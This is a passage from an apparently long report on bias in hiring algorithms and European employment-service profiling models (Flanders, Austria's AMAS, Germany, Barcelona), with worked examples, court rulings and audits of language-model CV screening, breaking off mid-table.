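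Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found a partial way around this at a Fortune 500 company that randomly assigned applications to CV screeners, some stricter than others. If the screeners had noticed useful things that the data did not record, the people chosen by strict screeners should have done better at the later stages, but they did not. Bias reversal depends on such unrecorded knowledge, and someone who has only read a CV has little of it, so a higher bar at the CV stage is less likely to produce a favourable prediction than a higher bar at the interview.

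### Learning from inconsistent recruiters

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes a different way a model can improve on biased recruiters. His recruiters are also inconsistent, because mood or other irrelevant circumstances affect their choices. Each time, a recruiter picks one of two candidates to interview. The candidate from the favoured group would pass the interview with probability *p₀*, and the candidate from the disfavoured group with a higher probability *p₁*. The recruiter picks the better candidate with probability *q*, which is at most one half.

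The records do not show whom the recruiter interviewed, so the label is 1 for people who were interviewed and passed, and 0 for everyone else. The model therefore learns a score of *q* × *p₁* for the disfavoured group and (1 − *q*) × *p₀* for the favoured group. It then always picks the candidate with the higher score.

Suppose *p₁* is 60% and *p₀* is 30%. If recruiters pick the better candidate 40% of the time, the better candidate scores 24% and the weaker one 18%, so the model always picks the better candidate. If recruiters pick the better candidate only 20% of the time, the scores are 12% and 24%. The model then always picks the weaker candidate, and the better one loses the 20% chance that the recruiters' inconsistency had provided.

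If recruiters are biased but perfectly consistent, the model copies their decisions exactly, and its predictions fit the old records very well, as the St George's program's predictions did. Cowgill finds that models tend to fit the records less closely where they have the most potential to reduce bias.

The optimistic result holds only if the disfavoured candidates are better by a large enough margin. If the two groups are equally good, the favoured group gets the higher score whenever *q* is below one half. This happens in the worked example with the label "hired and rated good", where half of each group is suitable but the scores are 20% and 14%. Inconsistent recruiters would therefore not help second-generation applicants who are only as good as the majority. Cowgill also shows that if the people grading outcomes undervalue the disfavoured group too heavily, no amount of inconsistency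 in selection can correct the model.

He tested the approach in a field experiment at a large multinational company. The company trained a model on four years of applications for software engineering jobs to predict who would get an offer, and the model then overrode human screeners' decisions in randomly chosen cases. Candidates picked only by the model were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those picked by both the model and the screeners. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. With the model, the company also hired more women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious universities. The largest gains came from candidates whom screeners had been unlikely to pick but had judged inconsistently. The experiment covered one job in one location, so the result may not carry over to the children of immigrants in Europe, but it shows that a model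 trained on biased records can widen access to jobs.

### The more profitable label

Profits could also influence which label a firm chooses. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) simulates a firm that inherits hiring records from a prejudiced manager. All the applicants belong to the disadvantaged group. The firm trains a model to predict either whether the people hired turned out to be qualified or whether the manager hired an applicant.

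The simulations used 1,000 applicants to create the records and 5,000 later ones to test the models. Half of the applicants were qualified. A qualified hire earned the firm 5 units and an unqualified one cost it 6, so the firm accepted every applicant with a score above 6/11 (about 55%), the point above which it expected a profit.

Jin found a single level of prejudice at which the two labels were equally profitable. The firm earned more by predicting qualification when prejudice was below that level, and more by predicting the manager's decision when it was above. The simulations produced this pattern with several distributions of applicants' recorded traits. He also proved it for continuous distributions under some assumptions, including that a firm would lose money if it hired everyone.

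Bias reversal explains the result. A very prejudiced manager hires only outstanding people, so the model that predicts qualification scores almost everyone too highly. The firm then hires nearly every applicant and loses an average of half a unit on each. At this extreme, the model that predicts the manager's decision, and so copies the prejudice, is more profitable only because it rejects nearly everyone, which costs the firm nothing.

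The result also depends on the firm having no limit on how many people it hires. Both of Jin's scores rise with the same recorded trait, so they rank the applicants in the same order. A firm hiring a fixed number of people from this group would choose the same ones with either label.

### Why deleting origin is not enough

Removing origin from the features still leaves proxies for it, such as the language spoken at home. Suppose that in Case A, with the label "hired", 80% of the second generation and 10% of the majority speak another language at home. A model that uses home language in place of origin learns that employers hired 18.3% of the people who speak another language at home and 23.6% of those who do not. Its scores average 19.4% for the second generation and 23.1% for the majority. This gap of 3.7 points is about half the 7.5 points that the model would learn from origin directly.

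The gap would grow to about 5 points if the model had a second, equally informative proxy, such as district, that was unrelated to the first within each group. Majority applicants who speak another language at home would receive the lower score, and second-generation applicants who do not would mostly avoid the penalty.

When the proxies together identify origin perfectly, removing origin from the model's inputs doesn't change its predictions. Rambachan and Roth point out that this applies to bias reversal too, so a model without origin could still favour the disadvantaged group. With imperfect proxies, removing origin can even make the model favour the majority instead. Suppose the higher bar in Case B mainly affects second-generation applicants who speak the national language at home. Those who clear it perform unusually well, and a model without origin will associate their performance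 with speaking that language at home, which mostly benefits the majority.

Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025), in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, used a simulation to test the effect of deleting such information. They generated 5,000 recruitments with five candidates each to train the models and 500 more to test them. Every candidate had five job-related traits, five traits that could attract discrimination, and five proxies that correlated with the second set of traits at 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. In a perfect recruitment, the candidate with the best average on the job-related traits got the job. In runs with discrimination, recruiters refused to consider candidates who scored too low on the second set of traits, which excluded between 3% and 97% of candidates. In other runs, candidates underperformed because they were aware of a stereotype about their group.

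Wang and colleagues trained five standard kinds of model to predict who got the job, using 100 datasets for each setting, and checked how often each model picked the candidate who would have been hired in a perfect recruitment. Accuracy fell from about 97% with unbiased training data to about 55% in the worst cases, compared with 20% for picking at random. More complex models did no better than logistic regression, although they were not fully tuned. A method that compares each candidate with similar past candidates sometimes did slightly better when the data were mildly biased.

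Anonymising the files improved accuracy by around 25% when the bias was extreme and the proxies were weak, but made almost no difference when the proxies were strong. The logistic regression gave the proxies little weight until the original traits were removed. Wang and colleagues note that correlations as high as 0.8 are very rare in practice, so anonymisation may work better on real files than it did with strong proxies. But real files can contain far more than five proxies, and many weak ones can together identify a group well. The simulation used only the label "got the job", so it did not test whether a performance label would have reversed the bias.

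### Different error rates without discrimination

A model can make different kinds of mistakes about two groups even if nobody has discriminated. Suppose a profiling model, like those developed by the Austrian and Flemish employment services, flags jobseekers who it predicts will still be out of work after six months. Suppose also that 30% of majority and 40% of second-generation jobseekers are still out of work by then, and that the rates differ only because a large factory has closed in a district where many of the second generation live.

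| | Majority | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Still out of work after six months | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Flagged jobseekers still out of work | 150 of 250 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Other jobseekers still out of work | 150 of 750 (20%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| False positive rate (share flagged among those who found work) | 100 of 700 (14%) | 200 of 600 (33%) |
| False negative rate (share not flagged among those still out of work) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 100 of 400 (25%) |

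A flag is equally accurate in both groups, with 60% of flagged jobseekers in each still out of work after six months. But among jobseekers who find work within that time, those in the second generation are more than twice as likely to have been wrongly flagged. Whether this harms them depends on whether the service gives flagged jobseekers more help or less.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation behind this:

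FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

*FPR* and *FNR* are the false positive and false negative rates, *p* is the base rate and *PPV* is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. If *PPV* is the same in two groups but *p* differs, at least one error rate must also differ. She used this to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending. Its high-risk label was about equally reliable for black and white defendants, but black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been labelled high-risk. In the data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

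*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates 20,000 people in two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and finds a gap in error rates at every shared threshold. Separate thresholds can equalize the error rates, but a flag may then mean different things in the two groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) notes that less accurate predictions can lower a group's false positive rate, so a lower rate does not always mean better treatment.

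A gap in error rates is therefore weak evidence of discrimination by itself. But the equation does not rule out discrimination, because it also holds if employers caused the difference in base rates by rejecting second-generation applicants.

### When predictions shape later labels

Once employers act on a model's scores, its predictions affect the records used to train the next model. Suppose employers in Case A start using a model trained on "hired", and an applicant's chance of getting a job changes in proportion to the score. The model scores the second generation 30% lower than the majority. If managers follow the scores and also keep discarding three in ten second-generation applications, the second generation's hiring rate falls from 17.5% to 12.3%, while the majority's stays at 25%. A model retrained on the new records learns the larger gap, and the second generation's rate falls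 to 8.6% in the next round.

If managers instead stop discriminating and follow the scores, the rate stays at 17.5%, because each new model learns the old penalty from the results of the previous one.

This example assumes that recruiters do what the model recommends, and there is some evidence that they do. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, describes University of Washington studies where people followed biased recommendations about 90% of the time. When Cowgill told screeners what the model had decided, they deferred to it. Replacing inconsistent recruiters with a model also removes the occasional unusual choices that a later model could have learned from.

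With performance labels, a model that overrates a group is more likely to be corrected than one that underrates it. In Case B, the model overrates the second generation, so the firm hires more of them. If it hires on the score alone, only half of the new employees will do well, and the next model's estimate will be lower. In Case C, the model underrates the second generation. If the firm then stops hiring them, it gets no new ratings that could correct the mistake.

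Li and colleagues studied this problem using the Fortune 500 company's applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They simulated a conventional model that selected the applicants most likely to be hired if interviewed, and updated it with the outcomes of those it selected. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4.2% of those the model selected for interview, down from 9.4% under human screeners. Some of the drop may come from the original records rather than the updates.

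The team also tested a model that adds a bonus to an applicant's score when that score is uncertain. An applicant with an unusual background can then get an interview because the firm would learn more from the result. This model raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3%. The company would have hired an estimated 27% of the applicants it selected, compared with 32% for the conventional model and 10% for the human screeners. The figures for the two models are estimates because the company never used either model, and outcomes exist only for people it interviewed.

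## Models trained on European employment records

Public employment services use profiling models to decide how much help to give a jobseeker. Employers do not see the scores, so a low score does not directly prevent anyone from getting an interview. But the models learn from records of who found work, and employers' rejections affect those records. In Flanders, for instance, De Cuyper and colleagues found that second-generation jobseekers of non-EU origin moved into work at lower rates, and the records include this difference.

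None of the studies of profiling models from Flanders, Austria and Germany reports results for people born in the country to immigrant parents. They group people by nationality or test only for differences between men and women, so their figures apply only partly to the second generation.

### Flanders: fewer errors, unequally shared

VDAB, the Flemish employment service, developed a model that predicts whether a jobseeker will stay unemployed for more than six months. The model is a random forest, which averages the scores of many decision trees, each built from a different random part of the data. A decision tree splits past jobseekers by one feature at a time, such as age and then time out of work, until the people on each branch have had similar outcomes. A tree's score for a new jobseeker is the share of people on the same branch who stayed unemployed.

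Decision trees can learn that a trait matters only in combination with another, for example that living in a particular district matters only for people without a diploma. This often makes them more accurate than a weighted sum. It also means a random forest has no single weight on origin or language that a developer could look up.

Desiere and Struyven (2020), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to classify Jobseekers*, compared the model's scores for 288,756 jobseekers with their actual outcomes. They set the "high-risk" threshold where the model was most accurate, then looked at the people who found work. They did the same for a traditional rule that treats everyone with a low level of education as high-risk.

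| Wrongly called high-risk, among people who found work | Foreign origin | Belgian origin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 39% | 15% | 2.6 |
| Rule based on low education | 43% | 23% | 1.9 |

The model made fewer of these errors than the rule in both groups, but jobseekers of Belgian origin benefited more. For every 1,000 people in each group who found work, the model wrongly labelled 80 fewer of Belgian origin and 40 fewer of foreign origin. Both error rates therefore fell, but they became proportionally more unequal. Desiere and Struyven describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and equity, and developed a graphical tool to show policymakers how it changes with the threshold. The model is preferable if the aim is to minimise wrong labels, and the rule if the aim is to keep the two groups' error rates similar, although the rule's rates are also far from equal.

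The study counts people as of foreign origin if they have, or used to have, a non-European nationality. Someone born in Antwerp to Moroccan parents who had already become Belgian would normally count as Belgian, while someone who arrived from Morocco last year counts as foreign. The 39% therefore covers many immigrants, who may have a foreign diploma or limited Dutch, and an unknown number of people born in Belgium. The 15% includes the rest of the second generation. The error rate for the second generation alone could lie between the two figures, but the study cannot show whether it does.

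Desiere and Struyven point out that unequal errors can arise without any discrimination in the data, as in the earlier example of the factory closure. But discrimination by employers may account for part of the difference in Flanders.

VDAB later removed origin from the model's features. Desiere and Struyven doubted that this helped, since the model still used language. Most people who speak little Dutch are not of Belgian origin, so a model can learn much of the difference between origin groups from language alone. Language skills also affect a person's chances in many jobs, so removing language too would probably make the predictions less accurate.

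### An equation from Austria

The Austrian employment service, AMS, began developing a profiling system called AMAS in 2016. Its contractor described the method in a public document, *Das AMS-Arbeitsmarktchancen-Modell* (Holl, Kernbeiß and Wagner-Pinter, 2018), which includes one complete equation. Anyone can therefore calculate the equation's result for a particular jobseeker, whereas the same calculation for the Flemish model requires access to its decision trees.

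The label is 1 for people who had at least 90 days of unsubsidised employment in the seven months after registering as unemployed, and 0 for everyone else. The equation is a logistic regression, like the small profiling model described earlier. It adds up whichever of the following weights apply to a jobseeker and converts the sum into a chance of finding work:

| Trait | Weight |
|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.10 |
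| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30–49; 50 or over | −0.13; −0.70 |
| Citizen of another EU country; of a non-EU country | +0.16; −0.05 |
| Apprenticeship or vocational school; higher secondary school or university | +0.28; +0.01 |
| Care responsibilities (counted only for women) | −0.15 |
| Health impairment | −0.67 |
| Production occupation rather than services | +0.17 |
| Employed for less than 75% of the recorded past | −0.74 |
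| Registered with the service in one; two; three or four of the past four years | +0.65; +1.19; +1.98 |
| At least one registered spell of 180 days or more | −0.80 |
| Past support measure; training; subsidised job | −0.57; −0.21; −0.43 |
| District of type 2; 3; 4; 5 | −0.34; −0.18; −0.83; −0.82 |

The starting value applies to an Austrian man under 30 who has no more than compulsory schooling and works in services. He has no health impairment, was employed for at least 75% of the recorded past without ever registering as unemployed in the past four years, and lives in a district of type 1, where the labour market is good. The equation gives him a 52% chance. The chance changes as follows if he differs only in the traits listed:

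| Difference from the starting case | Sum | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 52% |
| Non-EU citizenship | 0.05 | 51% |
| A completed apprenticeship | 0.38 | 59% |
| Little past employment | −0.64 | 35% |
| Little past employment, and a type 4 district | −1.47 | 19% |

The equation has no feature for parents' birthplace, so any penalty for second-generation citizens has to come through other traits, chiefly their work history and district. Critics of the system concentrated on its negative weights for women and for non-EU citizens. The weight for non-EU citizenship lowers the predicted chance of employment by only about one percentage point, and it does not apply to an Austrian citizen with immigrant parents.

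Suppose that 50% of second-generation citizens and 30% of majority citizens who otherwise match the starting case have little past employment. The groups' average scores would be 43.5% and 47.1%, a gap of 3.6 points, even though the equation gives two people with the same file the same score. If some of the second-generation citizens had worked little because employers had rejected them, those rejections would lower their scores. Any other cause of little past employment, such as a poor choice of apprenticeship, would also lower scores.

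For the same reason, the small weight on non-EU citizenship is weak evidence that non-EU citizens had nearly the same chances as Austrians. It measures the difference between people with the same work history. If employers' past treatment of non-EU citizens shortened their work histories, most of the resulting disadvantage would be included in the −0.74 weight for little past employment.

The district type depends on how many people in the area become unemployed compared with how many find work. Allhutter, Cech and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, warn that the district type could become a proxy for ethnic minorities. Whether it does depends on where those minorities live, and the published documents do not give the share of second-generation residents in each type of district. It is reasonable to include the district in a forecast, because finding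 work is harder where there are few vacancies. But if employers in an area reject many residents because of their origin, fewer people there find work, which can lower the score of everyone in the district, including people from the majority population.

Leaving out origin can also make a score too high. Suppose that majority citizens with a particular file have a 70% chance of finding work, while second-generation citizens with the same file have a 60% chance because employers treat them differently. If nine in ten people with that file belong to the majority, a model without origin will give everyone about 69%. It will overestimate the second generation's chances by nine points, and the service might conclude that they need little help.

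### Three groups with different amounts of help

AMS planned to divide jobseekers into three groups. The high-chance group would be people with more than a 66% chance of meeting the seven-month target. The low-chance group would be people with less than a 25% chance of working at least 180 days in the next two years. Everyone else would be in the middle group.

The published equation predicts only the seven-month target, so it determines only who enters the high-chance group. The jobseeker in the table with a 19% chance would not be in that group, but he could be in either of the other two, because a separate two-year model determines who enters the low-chance group.

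According to Allhutter and colleagues, the full system had 96 models, one for each combination of two targets, four populations and 12 points in a period of unemployment. The published equation is for people with a complete four-year record. Young adults, people with fragmented work histories and people with a "migration background" had separate models. Holl and colleagues explain that the records of recent immigrants are often incomplete, so the last category may have consisted mainly of people who had moved to Austria. But Allhutter and colleagues found no published definition of it, so it is unclear how the service would have classified a person born in Vienna to Turkish parents. A second-generation school-leaver would probably have come under the models for young adults.

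Even for people with complete records, the equation is a simplified version of the system. Its features allow 81,000 combinations of traits, and the developers could also use the share of people with each combination who had actually found work. AMS handles about 1.2 million cases a year, so even if every record were complete, each combination would average only about 15 cases. For unusual combinations, the observed share could easily be too high or too low by chance.

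AMS planned to give most help to the middle group, reasoning from experience that expensive programmes did little for people who would find work anyway or for those with very poor prospects. Allhutter and colleagues describe a plan to refer the low-chance group to outside organisations for less costly support. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, a trade-press report on a later judgment, describes a milder restriction, under which the low-chance group kept access to 90–95% of support measures but not to expensive specialised training. Even on this account, the system would have restricted the group's access to the kind of training most likely to lead to a skilled occupation.

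The rule for allocating help can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 jobseekers by their risk of staying unemployed.

| | Majority | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 people at highest risk | 50 | 50 |
| The next 300 people | 250 | 50 |
| The 600 people at lowest risk | 500 | 100 |
| Everyone | 800 | 200 |

A service that helps the 100 people at highest risk will reach 25% of the second generation and 6% of the majority. If it instead helps the next 300 people, it will reach 25% of the second generation and 31% of the majority. Whether the second generation gets priority therefore depends on which rule the service uses, even though the scores are the same.

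For an individual, too, the effect of a wrong prediction depends on the rule. Where a service gives extra help to everyone it considers high-risk, a jobseeker whom the model wrongly classifies as high-risk gets help they may not have needed. This can still be a burden if they have to attend a course instead of applying for jobs, or if an adviser starts to think of them as hard to place. But the more serious error is usually missing someone who will stay unemployed.

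Under the Austrian rule, underestimating someone's chances could help or harm them. Someone with a real 70% chance of meeting the seven-month target would have gained access to more support if the model had estimated 60%. Someone with a real 30% chance of meeting the two-year target would have lost access to specialised training if the model had estimated 20%. If employers' discrimination lowers the scores of second-generation jobseekers, some of them could move into the group that gets the most help while others move out of it. The published equation is not enough to determine which effect would be larger.

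### Predictions of work and the benefits of training

AMS, headed by Johannes Kopf, defended the system by saying that it reflected the "harsh reality" of the labour market. This is a reasonable defence of the forecasts, because a forecast that ignored discrimination would overestimate the chances of people who face it. It is a weaker defence of how AMS planned to use them, because a low chance of finding work does not by itself mean that a course would not help someone. To find out whether it would, AMS would need to compare similar people who did and did not take the course.

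The reason for a low score also matters. Training may greatly help someone who lacks a qualification, but for someone whom employers reject because of their name, another certificate might help less than a subsidised job or a personal introduction to an employer. Both people could have the same score. AMS had the legal right to collect data on employers' recruitment behaviour, as Allhutter and colleagues note, but did not use such data in the system. The features describe the jobseeker and the district, so the model cannot distinguish jobseekers who applied to employers that discriminate from those who did not.

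Under the equation, earlier decisions about training can also affect later ones. If the man in the starting case had registered as unemployed in one of the past four years, his chance would rise from 52% to 68%, which is enough for the high-chance group. Seasonal workers, whom employers lay off and rehire every year, may explain this surprising increase. If he had also attended a training course, his chance would be 63%, and with a general support measure instead, it would be 54%. Either would put him in the middle group.

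These weights may be negative because advisers sent people to courses when they expected them to struggle. The equation cannot separate that selection from the effect of the course, so the weights do not show that courses reduce people's chances. The same problem would arise with the label if AMS had used the system for several years. Allhutter and colleagues argue that people in the low-chance group would receive less support, find work less often as a result, and so appear to confirm the prediction in the next round of data. The strength of this loop would depend on how much the withheld training would have helped.

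AMS planned some protections. Advisers could overrule the classification, and jobseekers under 25 would keep receiving full support whatever their group. The agency also said it had chosen the thresholds so that most doubtful cases would fall into the middle group. Allhutter and colleagues point out that this conflicts with the original documentation, which describes a purely statistical method for choosing the thresholds. Deliberately widening the middle group would have protected more people from losing support but cost more, and AMS had introduced the system partly to save money.

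AMS told Austria's equal treatment ombud that the system did not break anti-discrimination law because ethnic origin was not among its features. The first section of the table of weights shows the limits of this argument. Two people of different origins with the same file get the same score, but their files can differ because of how employers treated them. AMS also acknowledged that a high proportion of refugees fell into the low-chance group. Refugees are immigrants, and many had only recently begun to look for work in Austria, so this result does not show how the system would have classified people who grew up there.

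### A reconstruction with young jobseekers in Vienna

In *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025) were the first to test the Austrian model on data about real jobseekers. They rebuilt the version for young adults from its published weights and applied it to 678 people under 25 who registered as unemployed in Vienna between April and September 2014. A survey had followed them for a year, and the researchers could link their answers to official employment records. For comparison, the researchers trained a new logistic regression on 70% of the sample and tested both models on the remaining 30%, about 200 people.

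The reconstructed model was right about 67% of the time and the new one 69%. Only half of the people whom the reconstructed model placed in the high-chance group found work, whereas the system's own documentation had reported 73%. The reconstructed model was therefore right about as often as a rule that places nobody in that group would be. It also identified only 15% of the people who did find work, so it would have saved the service little money.

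Some of the shortfall may come from the data. The jobseekers registered in 2014, before AMS had the system, and Achterhold and colleagues had to approximate some features from survey answers, for instance by using the number of children to represent care responsibilities. About 28% of the sample had taken part in an AMS-funded measure in the previous four years, and advisers may have given some of them more help during the study. The scores therefore predict how people did with the help available at the time, not how they would do without it.

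The study tested for unequal treatment only by sex, and the result contradicted what critics of the main equation had expected. Women in the sample were 9 percentage points more likely than men to find work. The model exaggerated this difference and was 19 points more likely to place women than men in the high-chance group. The study's two measures together imply that it placed about 21% of women and 2% of men there, although 2% of the men in a test sample of 200 can be only a few people. Some of the women in that group would have needed support, but AMS planned to give the group less of it. The favourable prediction was therefore a disadvantage for them, although the promise of full support for under-25s might have prevented any actual loss.

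Achterhold and colleagues then tried several ways of reducing the difference between women and men:

- Reweighing changes how much each past case counts in training. Suppose 20 of 50 women and 14 of 50 men found work. If sex and finding work were unrelated, there would be 17 in each group, so each woman who found work counts as 17/20 = 0.85 of a case and each man as 17/14 = 1.21. This reduced the difference between the sexes but did not remove it.
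- A second method replaces the features with new ones designed to keep useful information while hiding a person's sex. It brought the difference in high-chance classifications down to 9 points, the same as the real difference in outcomes, but it made the predictions worse than reweighing did on most measures.
- The third adds a fairness requirement to the training itself. Accuracy fell from 69% to 66%, and the difference between women and men fell from 30 points in the new logistic regression to 12.
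- The last method leaves the model alone and adjusts its decisions separately for women and men, so that both have similar error rates. Applied to the reconstructed Austrian model, it reduced the difference to 2 points, but the predictions became the least accurate of all those tested.

Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the corrections made the predictions fairer with only a modest loss of accuracy, but the original models were not very accurate. All the original and corrected models scored between 0.63 and 0.65 on a common measure of how well a model separates people who find work from those who don't. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and a perfect model scores 1.

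The results do not show that the same corrections would work for origin. Official records list a person's sex but seldom their parents' birthplace, which all four methods would need for at least some of the training data. The second generation is also a smaller group than women, so its error rates would be harder to estimate from a sample of this size. Achterhold and colleagues say future studies should test citizenship, but among young people in Vienna this would miss everyone with immigrant parents and an Austrian passport.

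More equal predictions may not lead to more equal employment. Achterhold and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zezulka and Genin, which found that satisfying common fairness criteria is not enough to close the gap in unemployment between women and men. The gap also depends on how the employment service uses the predictions and whether its programmes work.

### The Austrian ban and the court rulings

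AMS tested the system from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers on 1 January 2021. In August 2020, Austria's data protection authority prohibited its use from that date unless the agency had a suitable legal basis by then. According to a judgment by Austria's highest administrative court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023), the authority reasoned that the law set out the agency's tasks only in general terms and did not permit the agency to create new information about people through profiling.

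The authority also invoked Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. AMS replied that advisers always made the final decision. The authority accepted that internal guidelines required this but considered them too weak a safeguard, because an adviser might sometimes simply adopt the score.

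The Federal Administrative Court sided with AMS in December 2020, and the Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) overturned that ruling in December 2023. Earlier that month, the European Court of Justice had decided a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. According to PPC Land, the court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in what someone else does. The Austrian case therefore depended on how much the scores influenced advisers.

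On 1 September 2025, the Federal Administrative Court again ruled for AMS. It found that advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing their chances, were trained to do so independently, and could correct a classification without the system later changing it back. They also had to consider things the system left out, such as motivation, debt and housing. Offices monitored how often advisers made corrections, so that managers could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the score.

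These rules allow independent decisions but do not guarantee them, as the University of Washington studies of recruiters' deference to AI suggest. The Austrian court saw no indication that advisers treated the scores as decisive, but the advisers had used the system only in a trial. They might have relied on it more once it became compulsory and they were busy.

The ban had also covered storing the system's data, and AMS had deleted everything connected with the system in autumn 2020, so there was nothing left to use when the court ruled in the agency's favour. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the deletion destroyed almost all of an investment of around €2.5 million. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nonetheless describes the ruling as supporting the system's continued use. Kopf said the agency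 would not revive the system, and that today one would probably use AI instead of regression.

The dispute was about data protection, so the ruling does not settle whether the predictions were equally accurate for people of different origins. A replacement could meet the court's conditions on human oversight and still make more errors about the second generation. If it used a random forest or a neural network, it would also be much harder for outsiders to check than an equation with 23 weights.

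### Germany: similar accuracy, different people

For *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling: A German Case Study* (2021), Kern, Bach and colleagues trained several kinds of model on German administrative records to predict who would become long-term unemployed. The German employment service did not use these models, so the study concerns what such a system could do rather than what happened to real jobseekers.

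Achterhold and colleagues report that the models were similarly accurate but had very different effects on fairness. The models also tended to reinforce existing differences between women and men and between non-Germans and Germans. Which jobseekers counted as high-risk depended on the profiling scheme, including choices a developer might regard as minor technical details.

If two models are equally accurate, the usual tests give an employment service no reason to prefer either, yet one may direct far more help to jobseekers with a foreign nationality. The service would have to compare the models' effects on different groups before choosing. In Germany, a comparison by nationality would again split the second generation between the two categories, since those with German citizenship count as German.

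### When the service selects candidates

Some public employment services also choose candidates for employers, and a jobseeker who is ranked low can then miss out on an interview. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, receives vacancies from employers and sends back shortlists. Its staff search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial platform whose ranking method is secret. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

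Staff shortlisted 10.3% of Spanish candidates, 5.8% of those from other EU countries and 6.5% of those from outside the EU. Galdón-Clavell treats these figures as indicative only. Country of origin was missing from 14.5% of the records, and the data had no information on candidates' language skills, experience or qualifications beyond their level of education. The audit reports that there were just 242 non-EU candidates and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of non-EU candidates to employers. One person out of 242 would be 0.4%, so that percentage cannot be based on the 242 candidates.

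Even if the difference were reliable, its cause would be unclear. An employer may have asked for something that fewer immigrants had, the platform may have ranked them lower, or the staff may have passed over them. The agency kept no record of the search terms its staff used or the candidates the platform left out. The audit also has no separate figures for people born in Spain to immigrant parents.

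Barcelona Activa does not systematically collect information on what happens after it sends a shortlist, so a developer training a ranking model on its records would probably have to use "shortlisted" as the label. Unlike the labels in the Flemish and Austrian models, that label would record which candidates the agency's own staff chose from the profiles the platform had shown them.

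## Audits of hiring software and language models

Collier exposed the St George's program by changing an applicant's race and sex on the form and comparing the scores. Researchers audit hiring software the same way on a much larger scale, changing the name or another signal of origin on a CV and checking whether the software's score or ranking changes. The method is a matched-application experiment with a program in place of the employer.

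### How an audit works

Suppose an auditor has *n* CVs and gives each one first a majority name and then a minority name. The average effect of the name is

name effect = (1/n) × Σ (score with minority name − score with majority name)

The two versions of a CV can be identical in everything else. A human employer who received both would be suspicious, but a language model that receives each one in a separate request cannot compare them.

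*MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in language models, uses a borderline candidate for a project manager's job because a plainly suitable or unsuitable one would probably get the same score whatever the name. The candidate has the right amount of experience but only an internal certificate, and the employer prefers a formal one. On a scale from 1 to 5, both 3 and 4 would be reasonable scores, so the name could affect which one the model gives.

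Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to origin. A language model may answer the same request differently the second time, and small changes in the instructions also affect its answers. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, repeated some requests unchanged to measure how much the answers varied between identical requests.

A result of no difference also needs checking, because a program that gives every applicant the same score would treat all names equally but be useless for hiring. According to *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three language models, studies rarely confirm that their test could detect bias. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, audited eight AI platforms and found that several that seemed relatively unbiased could not tell relevant work experience from irrelevant.

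### What a name swap can miss

A ranking model trained on an employer's own records learns from that employer's past decisions. General language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn from huge amounts of text and then from further tuning, in which developers reward the kinds of answers they want. If such a model gives Turkish names lower scores, the cause may be associations in the text or a side effect of the tuning, but not the hiring record of the employer using it. An audit of a language model therefore provides little evidence about a ranking model trained on past hiring decisions.

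A name swap is also a weak test of a ranking model, which may not use names. The Case A model that used home language in place of origin scored the second generation nearly four points lower on average, but changing the name on a file would not change the score.

An auditor could find this difference by changing the home language along with the name. The survey *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues, 2025) notes that names and spoken languages in CVs may both correlate strongly with certain migration backgrounds. An auditor could also compare the average scores of real applicants from each group, but this requires data on their origin, and any real differences in their qualifications would also affect the averages.

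### Turkish and Arab names on Belgian CVs

Most published audits use American names and CVs. *Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2023) is the audit that best fits the second generation. Lippens tested ChatGPT in Dutch with 1,920 vacancies in 23 occupations from the website of VDAB, the Flemish employment service. He wrote 18 CVs for each vacancy, one for a man and one for a woman from each of nine origin groups, which made 34,560 combinations of a vacancy and a CV.

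The CVs for each vacancy differed only in the candidate's name. All the candidates had Belgian nationality, a bachelor's degree and the same language skills. A Turkish name on such a CV could belong to someone born in Belgium or to an immigrant who had become Belgian. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, had to rate from 1 to 100 how likely it would be to invite each candidate to an interview.

Candidates with Dutch names (meaning Dutch-language names, the majority in Flanders) scored 67.6 on average, and every other group scored lower:

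| Names | Points below Dutch names | Candidates reaching a cutoff of 75, per 100 with Dutch names |
|---|---|---|
| White American | 1.0 | 93 |
| Arab | 1.4 | 85 |
| Central African | 1.5 | 86 |
| Turkish | 1.7 | 86 |
| Eastern European | 2.4 | 83 |

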